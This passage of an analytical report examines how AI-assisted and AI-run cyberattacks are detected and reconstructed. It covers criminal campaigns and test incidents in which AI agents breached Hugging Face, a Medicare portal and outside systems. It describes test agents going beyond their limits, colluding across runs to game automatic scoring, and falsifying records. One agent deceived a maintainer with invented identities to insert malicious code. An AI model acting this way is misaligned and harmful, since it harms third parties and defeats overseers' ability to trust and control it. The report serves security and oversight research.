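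An AI company can hold a complete record of an attack without knowing it, and the record is useful only if something prompts a person to look at it. Anthropic says GTG-1002's sustained activity eventually triggered detection, and Guru and colleagues credit a mixture of automated safeguards and investigations for the wider set of bans. OpenAI looks for patterns across a user's behaviour because single requests are often ambiguous. In one of its cases, someone had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages.

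The companies publish few details about their detection methods, which is understandable because attackers can read the reports too. Without those details, outsiders can't estimate how much goes undetected. An attacker who made 50 requests a day would presumably be harder to find than one who made several per second, so published cases may overrepresent high-volume, highly automated operations.

When attackers use stolen accounts, the AI company still receives the requests, but they appear to come from the account's legitimate owner. The hacktivist's campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for roughly three weeks, including to attack other organisations. In such cases the provider may have an excellent record of the activity but be misled about who was responsible.

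When people buy access through a reseller, the AI company may know the reseller but not them. Anthropic found one Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold cheap access to Claude, secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model and stole their Anthropic login details. Anthropic would have no records of those requests to give an investigator, because they went to another company's model.

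Attackers also divide their work between models. In the cases OpenAI discovered, they typically planned with ChatGPT and carried out the plans with other models, according to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025). One company may then have records of the planning and another of the execution. If attackers run an open-weight model on their own machines, no AI company has a record of that use. Anthropic's and OpenAI's cases can't show how common such private use is, so they can't establish how much evidence investigators lose because of it.

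Anthropic and OpenAI also choose which cases to make public, and they have commercial interests in how readers understand those cases. An alarming case advertises a model's abilities, and Anthropic ended its account of GTG-1002 by recommending AI for defence. But too many such cases would make a company's safeguards look weak. Because these interests conflict, they don't show that the accounts are biased in one direction. They are still a good reason for outside researchers to examine a sample of the original records.

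### What bans and restricted releases can achieve

Anthropic banned GTG-1002's accounts as it identified them over ten days. A ban interrupts the attacker's work and may deprive the attacker of a carefully built set-up, but it doesn't remove an intruder from a victim's network. Anthropic found evidence that GTG-1002 had handed its access to other teams, who could have continued without Claude. Warning the victims was therefore at least as important as closing the accounts, because only the victims could lock the intruders out.

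Attackers can also move to another company. OpenAI disrupted an influence operation in 2024 and later concluded that the same actor was behind one that Anthropic exposed in 2025. The actor may have switched after the first ban or used both companies' models all along. Either way, OpenAI's ban alone did not stop the actor. OpenAI made the connection because Anthropic had published a detailed report, so sharing evidence at least makes it harder for a banned user to start again unnoticed.

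Bans work least well against stolen accounts. Cancelling a stolen key disrupts the legitimate owner's work, and an attacker who has more keys can switch to another. Lasting protection depends partly on thousands of customers keeping their keys safe, which an AI company can encourage but not guarantee.

Restricted releases act earlier, by limiting who can use a powerful model. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its Mythos or Fable models in the period up to August 2026. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the models were available for only the last few months of that period and Anthropic could count only what it detected. A Russian-speaking criminal group tested the restrictions more directly when it attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. It tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and Anthropic says all of them failed.

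A restriction loses much of its value once others can download a comparable model, which has recently taken about four to seven months. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may give defenders an advantage. Organisations that use the extra months to find and patch flaws benefit most.

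## What investigators found in real intrusions and on attackers' servers

When no AI company has a full record of an attack, investigators rely on evidence from the victims' machines and, if they can find it, the attacker's server. Their reports from the second half of 2026 describe AI agents carrying out most stages of real intrusions, usually with a person directing them. In November, Google reported a system that broke into websites without a person approving each attempt. Most of these attacks used familiar weaknesses, and several are well documented only because the attacker left a server open to the internet.

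### Working backwards from the victim

Incident responders, who deal with break-ins, usually start from a symptom and work backwards. They preserve the affected machine before evidence disappears, look for the earliest sign of the intruder, work out how the intruder got in, and search other machines for the same signs. PaperCut, an Australian company that makes print management software, describes one of its own investigations in *Behind the scenes* (2026).

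At 9:42 a.m. on 27 August 2026, an education customer told PaperCut that somebody seemed to have broken into its server. PaperCut first asked whether the customer had installed all the patches, because an old flaw would have been the simplest explanation. The customer's security team had isolated the machine almost immediately, which saved logs that might otherwise have been lost. The logs contained only a hint of how the attacker got in, but it was enough to suggest a different route, and by midday PaperCut staff were working on the assumption that they had a zero-day. At 5:05 p.m. a second customer, which had captured more detail, reported a similar attack. PaperCut could then reconstruct much more of the attack from the two sets of records.

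PaperCut's security advisory (2026) lists missing or unexpectedly shortened log files among the possible signs of a break-in. Even if an intruder deletes the record of what happened, the missing log is itself evidence of a break-in.

The victims' records showed how the attackers got in but not who they were. PaperCut said it knew nothing about them or their motives, and its account contains no evidence that they used AI. The company was more worried about what would happen next, because much of the damage from an earlier flaw in 2023 had come from other groups that joined in once enough information was public. PaperCut issued emergency patches the same day, according to SC Media. The second wave began four days later, and there was plenty of evidence that it involved AI.

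### What an attacker's server adds

Suppose an intruder attacks 500 schools and gets into 50. Each of the 50 has evidence only of its own break-in, and the other 450 may have only a few odd log entries that nobody reads. The intruder's server may hold a list of all 500 targets, the result of each attempt and notes on what to try next. It can also show how the intruder divided the work between people and AI. This is very hard to establish from a victim's logs because a request looks much the same whether a person or an AI decided to send it.

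Investigators can sometimes use such a server to check conclusions drawn from victims' logs. *相次ぐ不正アクセスの攻撃元の多くがAIであることを確認* (2026), by the security company GMOサイバーセキュリティ byイエラエ, describes one such check. The company had judged from victims' logs that AI was probably behind a series of break-ins at Japanese firms. It then examined the infrastructure behind the attacks and found ARTEX, an AI system for automated penetration testing. Penetration testers attack a client's systems with permission to find weaknesses, but the same software also works without permission.

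An attacker's records can be wrong, too. In the PaperCut campaign, one of the operator's checks counted a break-in as successful before it had happened, and a later version corrected the mistake. An investigator who relied on the early results would have overstated the damage. Claude's false reports of success also misled GTG-1002's operators.

The larger problem is selection bias. Attackers who leave a server open are presumably more careless than average, so the published cases may make AI-run attacks look easier to reconstruct than they usually are. Nobody knows how many operators used similar tools but kept their servers closed.

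### The PaperCut campaign

GreyNoise, an American security company, runs a network of sensors that attract attackers' scans. It had been watching one internet address since early July 2026 because of attacks on other companies' equipment. On 31 August, a probably Russian-speaking operator at that address began using AI to develop exploits for the two PaperCut flaws. The patch had been public for four days by then, so the flaws were no longer zero-days, as they had been for the first attackers.

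The operator took just under four hours to go from an empty workspace to the first real break-in, in Australia, and roughly two more to gain control of the accounts that administer that victim's whole network. The full campaign started the next morning and broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. GreyNoise eventually counted at least 440 compromised systems at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. Of those systems, 204 were in education, probably because schools and universities buy a lot of print management software.

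Using the exploits on this scale was more unusual than developing them so quickly. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, reports that security researchers had also used language models to produce working PaperCut exploits within a day of the flaws' disclosure.

The campaign broke into far more organisations than it fully controlled. GreyNoise saw the operator gain full control at only 12 organisations, or about 3% of those it identified. When successful, this took between 5 and 144 minutes. In some cases, days passed between the break-in and full control because the operator had not followed up, not because of any technical obstacle. The 3% therefore partly reflects how many victims the operator followed up on. A commercial web filter also blocked at least one attempt.

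The attacker used hundreds of agents running on Codex, OpenAI's coding-agent software, but with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek instead of one of OpenAI's. OpenAI's usage records would therefore probably have revealed little about the campaign.

Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* gives the best evidence of how the operator and the AI worked together. The company's investigators contained an attack on a PaperCut server, traced it to the address that GreyNoise was watching and found a directory that anyone could open. It held the project's tools, target lists, results and dated working notes. Several notes read as if an AI assistant had written them while working for a user, and they recorded finished tasks, obstacles and plans for the next session.

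The user was still involved. GreyNoise's timeline shows that the system asked for permission to continue about 80 minutes after work began, and the notes that Blackpoint Cyber recovered mention a long scan that the user interrupted. Blackpoint Cyber concludes that the campaign is "not evidence of fully autonomous exploitation". It thinks AI mainly made a large campaign easier to sustain, while the underlying techniques were familiar.

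One file in the notes sorts 291 failed attempts by cause, and 161 of them had failed at the same point. Repeating those attempts unchanged would probably have failed again. Ordinary scripts handled the repetition, while the AI seems to have helped diagnose failures and change the code between rounds. An agent that can do this gains more from a retry than one that repeats the same action, but the files don't include a comparable campaign without AI, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

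The operator had less control over the agents than intended. The agents had a list of 28 countries to avoid, beginning with Russia, China and Hong Kong, yet 20 of the 440 compromised systems were in those countries. GreyNoise thinks the agents departed from their instructions. Blackpoint Cyber found that the operator's country rules changed during the campaign, and that a later instruction excluded four countries where 16 of the 20 systems were located. Those four were already on the list the evening before the main launch, so the later instruction may have been a reminder. Inaccurate location data could also explain some of the mistakes.

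### A credential theft in under six hours

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described attackers moving from early experiments with AI to using it on an industrial scale. The September edition reported a much more automated operation from the second quarter. CyberInsider says that edition drew on Mandiant's investigations, Google's tracking of known attackers and activity that Google's own defences had detected.

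The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes a financially motivated attacker who broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure and used it to run a team of AI agents that stole thousands of third parties' credentials. Planning, building and running the operation took less than six hours in total. A theft this fast could easily be over long before a typical victim noticed anything.

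According to ITPro, the attacker supplied a simple prompt for an AI coding chatbot and a set of written instructions that the agents used as a playbook. The six hours don't include the time spent writing or obtaining those instructions, which may have contained much of the expertise.

Despite this case, Google said in September that it had not seen fully autonomous attack pipelines used against real targets, according to Riley. Google evidently did not count an operation as fully autonomous if a person had started it for a particular purpose, even if it was large and fast. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, told The Hacker News that criminals would move toward attacks that happen faster than defenders can respond.

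Google also suspects that a China-linked group, UNC6508, broke into cloud environments to run an open-weight model there, which kept the group's requests out of AI companies' records. But a model running on a victim's machines uses the victim's computing power and may leave records with the victim and the cloud provider, though these records may go unchecked.

### Automated penetration testing in the wrong hands

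By October, several investigators were finding ready-made penetration-testing frameworks in real attacks. On 30 October, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) described recent intrusions that attackers had largely automated with such frameworks, and advised organisations on how to respond.

Much of the detailed evidence comes from Japan. GMOサイバーセキュリティ byイエラエ found ARTEX on a server aimed almost entirely at Japan. Its targets included about 20 Japanese companies, nine of them in the same line of business. The company then found six more servers that used AI to attack mainly Japanese firms, each targeting a different mix of industries, such as insurance and finance or online retail. Another security company, CrowdStrike, had reported the use of ARTEX against South Korean financial institutions from late September. The way targets were grouped by country and industry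 suggests that somebody chose them deliberately, though AI agents may have carried out the rest of the attacks.

In late October, TrendAI, Trend Micro's business security division, published an account of three other operations against Japan. It had analysed three exposed server environments containing tools, target lists, results and command histories. Trend Micro's *ARTEXだけではない* (2026) emphasises that AI's role varied greatly between the operations.

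AI did most of the work in the first case. The operator used CyberStrikeAI, an open-source penetration-testing tool, which divided the attack among 44 agents and covered everything from reconnaissance to stealing data and writing reports. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) says the platform checked at least 19 identifiable organisations for weaknesses within a short period in October, at least 16 of them in Japan. It produced a report on each in the same format, with an index of the evidence. A report shows that the platform examined an organisation but doesn't establish that it broke in, so the 19 were targets and not necessarily victims.

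A person led the second operation, using a language model to speed up planning and programming. It lasted 24 days in August and September. One victim had not changed the default password on a mapping server. The intruder took land and commercial records, Windows credentials and email data. The operation also targeted other organisations' AI services, apparently to obtain computing capacity cheaply. If that worked, the attacker's AI requests would have come from those organisations' systems.

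In the third case, the AI only helped to write tools and scripts. The operator was experienced, had established routines for automation and keeping track of evidence, and had run an estimated six or more campaigns between January and October. This operator was active for much longer than the other two, although AI played the smallest part. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they don't support the idea that more automation makes an attacker more formidable.

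TrendAI found no evidence that the three operations had the same operator, and it didn't know which AI models they used. The attackers mostly got in through exposed old systems and poor settings. TrendAI wrote that "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors", but attackers can now try thousands at once. This fits the premise about scale better than the premise that AI gives attackers new abilities.

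The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* (2026) reports that an investigation had found around 1,000 suspected attack servers since October. JPCERT/CC, which coordinates Japan's response to computer security incidents, was tracking 600 to 700 of them. Most hosted tools such as ARTEX, which searched for weaknesses and stole configuration files. One operator can rent many servers, so there could be far fewer attackers than servers. JPCERT/CC's analyst Ken Sajo said AI attacks were still at an early stage and expected more sophisticated ones.

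### exploit_agent

On 16 November Google reported a kind of pipeline that it had not yet seen as of September, by its own account. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a shift from basic prompting to autonomous multi-agent frameworks. Its most important example was exploit_agent, which is the name of the framework, not of the people behind it. The framework monitors popular web applications for patches, uses AI models to infer which flaw each patch fixes, then writes an exploit and runs it.

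Google found the framework on an exposed staging server, a machine where an attacker keeps tools and stolen material. Riley, Otto and Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026) all describe the discovery, but none explains how Google found the server. If a victim's logs led Google there, ordinary monitoring would have contributed to the discovery. If Google found it through a general search for open servers, the victims may not have noticed anything.

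The server held data from victims, along with scripts for exploring networks, guessing passwords and installing backdoors on websites. One script removed backdoors that rival attackers had left. Most of the victim data related to French websites in media, entertainment and education. The data are good evidence that somebody had successfully attacked real organisations, but they don't show how many, how much harm the thefts did, or whether the operator preferred French sites or found more of them vulnerable.

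Google suspects a Russian-speaking operator because the code contains Russian comments. One, in a configuration file, is an instruction to enter the access keys for the AI services "right here, not in the chat". This sounds like a coding assistant's advice to its user, in which case an AI wrote the comment for someone who spoke Russian to it. However, the developer and the operator may be different people, and anyone can add Russian comments to mislead investigators. Google named no group or state, which seems appropriate given this evidence.

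The claim that the whole process ran without a person is also an inference. Google had the stolen data and the software, which was set up to launch exploits without asking for approval. Both are consistent with the system having worked as designed. But the same server also held scripts that a person could have run by hand, and some of the data may have come from those. A log covering one victim from the release of a patch to the theft would show whether a person was involved in that case. The press accounts mention no such log, though Google may have more evidence than it has released.

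Google's claim was narrower than some of the headlines. It said attackers had used AI tools to fully automate "vulnerability discovery and exploitation" for the first time. Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, told Information Age that this was the first example "that we identified" of an attacker using language models to find the flaw, write the exploit and gain access. Her description covers the early part of an attack chain and doesn't establish whether a person directed what happened inside the victims' systems or whether anyone made money from the attack. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, was more cautious, describing a system set up to go from a published fix to an "attempted break-in" without a person steering each step.

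exploit_agent used both commercial models and models that ran locally, so AI companies may have records of part of the work. The keys in the configuration file could help them find the accounts.

Google thinks attackers may find it more efficient to use AI on known flaws than to search for zero-days, because a patch narrows down where to look. It also considers attackers highly likely to keep using such frameworks. The same report describes attackers who used other frameworks for individual steps, including in an intrusion in the American aerospace sector. For now, unrestricted agents tend to be noisy, which makes them easier to detect.

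### How the cases compare

| Case | Stages automated | Human role | Outcome | How discovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credential theft, second quarter of 2026 | Planning, building and running the theft | Supplied a prompt and a playbook | Thousands of credentials taken in under six hours | Google's investigations and monitoring |
| PaperCut campaign, August–September 2026 | Exploit development, target lists, break-ins, fixing errors | Set tasks, interrupted work, excluded countries | 440 systems compromised; full control at 12 organisations | Monitoring by GreyNoise; a customer's incident led Blackpoint Cyber to an open directory |
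| ARTEX attacks on Japan, autumn 2026 | Automated penetration testing | Probably chose the country and industries | About 20 companies targeted from the first server | Victims' logs, then the attacker's server |
| CyberStrikeAI operation, October 2026 | Nearly all, from reconnaissance to reports | Set up the platform; probably chose targets | At least 19 organisations checked for weaknesses | Exposed server |
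| Human-led operation against Japan, August–September 2026 | Parts of planning and programming | Directed the attack | Land and commercial records, credentials and email data stolen | Exposed server |
| Experienced operator in Japan, January–October 2026 | Writing of tools and scripts | Ran the campaigns | At least six campaigns | Exposed server |
| exploit_agent, reported November 2026 | Finding patched flaws, writing and running exploits | Set up the framework and supplied keys | Stolen data, mostly from French websites | Exposed server |

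People were involved in every case, but at different times. A person started the six-hour theft as a particular operation, whereas exploit_agent's operator started a system, after which a software vendor's patch could prompt the next attack. The operator might not have been watching when exploit_agent attacked a website, or have heard of the website until the data arrived. This is probably why Google treated exploit_agent as a new threshold, even though the earlier theft was faster than many human operations and its result was better documented.

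The outcomes are hard to rank because investigators counted different things, such as credentials, compromised systems and organisations checked. The PaperCut campaign had the most confirmed break-ins, and its operator was clearly still giving instructions.

### Older attacks that ran by themselves

Fully automated cyberattacks predate exploit_agent by decades, so the claim that it carried out the first one is wrong if taken literally. In November 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program that exploited flaws and guessed passwords to copy itself to thousands of computers, without anyone approving its targets. The Slammer worm of January 2003 infected most of the vulnerable machines on the internet within about ten minutes, far faster than any of the AI-run campaigns above. It used a flaw that Microsoft had patched six months earlier.

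These worms could exploit only the flaws they were written to exploit. Once enough people had installed the patch, Slammer ran out of new victims. If Google's account is right, exploit_agent, unlike the worms, can write a new exploit when a vendor publishes a new patch, so installing one patch doesn't protect anyone from later exploits. The claimed first is more accurately described as the first time an AI system found flaws, wrote exploits for them and used them on real victims without a person approving the steps.

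In November 2025 Anthropic presented GTG-1002 as the first documented large-scale attack without "substantial human intervention", according to Security Today's *AI Used as Part of Sophisticated Espionage Campaign* (2025). People had approved the important steps, so the claim holds only if those approvals don't count as substantial intervention.

Trend Micro's *兆候はすでにあった* reports that security researchers documented a July 2026 ransomware attack that an AI agent planned and carried out on a live system by itself, from the first exploit to the destruction of data. The agent covered more of the attack chain than Google claims for exploit_agent, though every weakness it used was old and well known. The attack could not work as extortion because the agent didn't save its encryption key and gave a placeholder instead of a working payment address, so the victim had no way to pay or to recover the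 data from the attacker.

Google's September statement came after that attack. Google may not have counted a single agent's attack as a pipeline, or it may have meant only the attacks its own investigators had seen. These claims of a "first" depend on which stages a company counts and which attacks it knows about. An earlier attack could have gone unnoticed if it worked perfectly and left no exposed server.

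### What security vendors stand to gain

Nearly all of this evidence comes from security companies that sell protection against the threats they describe. Google Threat Intelligence Group offers readers of its November report a product demonstration, and its October report has a link for contacting Mandiant's consultants. Reporting a "first" also attracts more press coverage than reporting another break-in through an old flaw.

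An earlier case shows why outside confirmation is desirable. In February 2026 Bloomberg and others reported that an attacker had used Claude to steal some 195 million tax and residents' records from Mexican government bodies. The security company Gambit Security had investigated the attack. 佐々木 (2026) notes in *高度なサイバー攻撃キャンペーンにおけるAI悪用によるスケール化のインパクトと対策*, a paper from Japan's defence research institute, that two of the supposed victims, the national electoral institute and the government of Jalisco state, denied any harm. As of May, the Mexican government had made no detailed official statement. The denials don't disprove the report, because organisations have reasons not to admit a break-in, but both sides have an interest in the matter and outsiders can't tell which is right.

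The autumn reports include details that a company would have left out if it only wanted to cause alarm. In September, Google declined to call the six-hour theft fully autonomous. Blackpoint Cyber explicitly rejected the same label for the PaperCut campaign, and TrendAI described one of its three operators as barely dependent on AI. JPCERT/CC, which is not a vendor, also reports widespread use of AI attack tools. Together, these reports make it very likely that attackers now use agents in real intrusions on a considerable scale.

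The claim that no human was involved at any stage has much less support, because it rests mainly on one company's interpretation of one server's contents. Google could let another organisation examine those contents without publishing the framework. The most useful check would be to compare the times of patches, exploits and thefts with any signs of a person at work, and to ask some of the French victims whether their logs match what was found on the server.

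## Intrusions by AI agents under test

In June and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and AISI were training or testing attacked outside systems without being told to. These accidents provide evidence that criminal cases rarely do. A tester knows what instructions the agent received and has a log of its actions, often including its written reasoning, whereas Google had to infer from an exposed server that nobody was steering exploit_agent. The victim has separate records to compare with the tester's log. Because the systems were real, defenders also had a chance to notice the attacks.

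### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July, OpenAI was using ExploitGym, the benchmark of 898 known flaws, to test GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it never intended to release. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were supposed to work on their assigned flaws in an isolated environment. Instead, they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a website where people publish and download AI models and datasets, after inferring that it might host material related to their tasks.

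The agents ran code on 41 of the workers, or server processes, that handle datasets on Hugging Face's live site. They collected passwords and keys, gained administrator access to parts of the company's cloud systems and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from a single worker to administrator access in several groups of servers.

The effect on customers was small. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's timeline, in which the agents opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or CyberGym. The only customer records they read were technical data about search queries. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets.

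Both companies first concluded that the agents wanted to steal the test solutions. Hugging Face's logs could show which files the agents opened, but not why. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) read the agents' reasoning in about 1,300 transcripts at OpenAI's offices, on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were exchanging messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents' main aim seems to have been slightly different from what the companies first thought: to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it.

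Impossible tasks were part of the cause. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. An agent that kept trying to solve an unsolvable task eventually looked for another way to pass.

### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. The agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers on Saturday 11 July, and the last action the company recovered was on Monday afternoon, about 46 hours later. In its disclosure that Thursday, Hugging Face said it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", so the agents probably went undetected for most of the weekend. The company uses language models to sort its security alerts, and it detected the agents from a combination of signals. It has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a responder within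 minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

The timeline covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, some of them on other companies' systems. Even if only half involved Hugging Face, the agents still took 8,800 actions there. At the 0.1% chance of detection per action assumed earlier, defenders would notice an intruder after about 1,000 actions on average. Either the chance per action was much lower, or the agents set off alarms that nobody acted on immediately.

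Hugging Face was able to reconstruct most of the attack. It used AI to analyse more than 17,000 logged events and says this took hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but they refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator's material from an attacker's. It then used the open-weight model GLM-5.2. The agents had encrypted many of their payloads, but Hugging Face deciphered most of them. Much of the evidence came from the agents' logs, which the company recovered from an outside server the agents were using.

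A victim can have an unusually good record of an AI-run attack and still not be able to tell who was responsible. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement and published its account without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It didn't even know whether the attacker had used a commercial model or an open-weight one.

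OpenAI had the missing evidence but had not connected it with the attack. Its staff had also had several earlier warnings:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents using internet access that they should not have had.
- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but they decided that they did not need to stop it.
- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had caused an outage, staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. They made repairs, and the tests resumed two days later.

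On 17 July OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Another alert followed on 19 July. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but the company made this judgement after it knew what to look for. The earlier alerts also reached people, but they did not realise how serious the behaviour was.

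### AISI's incident

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers from one of its test systems. The transfers attracted attention because they went through Tor, a network that people use to disguise where their internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of seven models on two cyber ranges. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The institute's technical report, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), also gives 122 runs and 19 actions.

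On these figures, Mythos 5 went beyond the test's limits in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (3%). The difference is hard to interpret because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. AISI says most of the 19 actions came from one sustained line of activity.

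In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considered this the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

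None of the most serious attempts succeeded, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. But it says the margin was sometimes narrow and depended on people being careful. No technical barrier would have stopped the malicious code if the maintainer had been tired or too trusting.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they didn't have to break out of anything to misuse it. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that AISI had not explicitly told them what they must not do online. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task appear impossible to the agent within the rules. This can't be the whole explanation, because some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed. AISI is also unsure when, or whether, the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

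### The Medicare portal

The earliest breach, in Australia, was the last to become public. On 18 June, an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while researching the country's public healthcare costs. The portal lets anyone download overall figures about the scheme. The model was still in training and for internal use only. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that the model reached four government systems that month.

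According to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026), the government said the agent had accessed public and non-public files. OpenAI described these as aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had also written files to an internal server. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reported on 24 September that investigators were still examining this claim and that OpenAI's account did not confirm it. The government and OpenAI both said there was no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

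OpenAI discovered the breach in mid-August, while reviewing old training and test records because of the Hugging Face incident. On 10 September it emailed a general inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Staff checked the inbox once a day and read the message on 11 September. Services Australia informed the national cyber agency on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September.

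OpenAI emailed the agency 84 days after the breach. It took about two months to learn what its model had done, then waited nearly four more weeks to tell the agency. Better monitoring could have shortened the first delay. OpenAI chose the second because it wanted to finish investigating and send a detailed account, and it now says it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for both the access and the response. If the weakness was still there in August, anyone else who found it could have used it while OpenAI was preparing its account.

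| Incident | Activity on outside systems | Time until the tester noticed | Time from then until those affected heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July inside its systems | Eight days from the first access to the decisive alert; nine to the link with Hugging Face | One day, though Hugging Face already knew of the break-in |
| AISI | 25–28 July | Up to three days | No more than eight days for GitHub, the code-hosting site involved |
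| Medicare portal | 18 June | About two months | Nearly four weeks |

The victims also found out in different ways. Hugging Face detected its intruder without the tester's help, and the open-source maintainer spotted something wrong with the code, but Services Australia learned of its breach from OpenAI's email. A brief visit to a public website is probably harder to distinguish from ordinary traffic than thousands of actions inside a company's private systems. The Medicare access did leave traces in OpenAI's records, which had existed since June, but nobody had looked at them.

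### Attack chains on live systems

The Hugging Face case is the best evidence so far that agents can carry out most of an attack chain against a real company. The agents chose the target, broke in, gained higher permissions, spread to other systems and took data, and nobody approved the steps. The agents' transcripts and the victim's logs record the same attack.

Hugging Face had a security team, which AISI's simulated networks lacked. The team stopped the attack, but only after the agents had obtained administrator-level access, so active defenders may not stop an AI-run attack before it partly succeeds.

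Sharing what they found also helped the agents. An agent that got past an obstacle could tell hundreds of others, which then started from that point. OpenAI had intended to keep many of these agents' test runs separate. AISI saw this sharing on a smaller scale when later agents reused what an earlier one had left on GitHub. A criminal could arrange such cooperation deliberately.

But few criminals could copy the conditions at OpenAI. The company launched tens of thousands of agents and gave some of them far larger reasoning budgets than its customers can buy. Greenblatt (2026) estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, the model customers could use, accounted for only about 5% of the activity. The research model did most of the rest. The incident is therefore better evidence of what attackers may be able to do later than of what an ordinary criminal could do that summer.

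Many of the methods were familiar. *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, from the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks for the security community, describes the speed and autonomy as new but not the methods. It emphasises that the agents relied heavily on exposed credentials and recommends familiar remedies, such as giving each account as few permissions as possible. This advice is sound but slightly understates what happened, because the agents also found and exploited previously unknown flaws that no available patch would have fixed.

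### How accidents differ from deliberate attacks

In all three incidents, the models lacked some or all of the safeguards that the public encounters. OpenAI and AISI had turned off filters against hacking to measure the models' full abilities. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that the model in the Medicare case also lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. In preliminary experiments after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave models the instructions and software that its customers use. The models' tendency to break into systems outside an ExploitGym task fell to less than 1% of its previous level, which is reassuring only about customers' agents.

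The agents also had no criminal aim. They were trying to pass a test or finish a piece of research, and they did not demand a ransom or look for a buyer. Their aims probably explain the limited harm at Hugging Face better than its defences do. The agents there had administrator-level access and a large collection of stolen keys, but they mostly opened files about a benchmark.

No published account says that anyone told the agents to stay hidden, so their visibility is weak evidence of how visible an agent would be if an attacker told it to hide. Even so, in about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents had falsified the record of some of their actions. The examples were small, easily spotted tests, and the agents were mostly trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people. OpenAI says no tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use, which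 is hard to reconcile with the falsified entries unless the company means a different set of logs. A tester's records are much better than what investigators usually have, but they are still worth checking against the victim's.

Published accidents are also a selective sample, because they include only those that somebody found. The Medicare breach might have stayed undiscovered if the Hugging Face intrusion had not prompted OpenAI to search its old records. AISI is now auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody noticed at the time.

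## Whether AI-written code and AI-run attacks can be recognised

In the accidents at OpenAI and AISI, the testers eventually learned from their logs what the agents had done. After a criminal attack, defenders usually have no such logs and must judge from code and behaviour whether AI was involved. This has often been easy in recent attacks, because agents work fast and explain what they are doing as they go. It is harder to tell whether a model wrote a particular program, and knowing that AI was involved seldom helps identify the person responsible. The accuracy of the claim that AI-run attacks leave no traces therefore depends on whether it means that nobody notices the attack, that nobody can reconstruct it, or that nobody can say who did it.

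### Whether anyone notices

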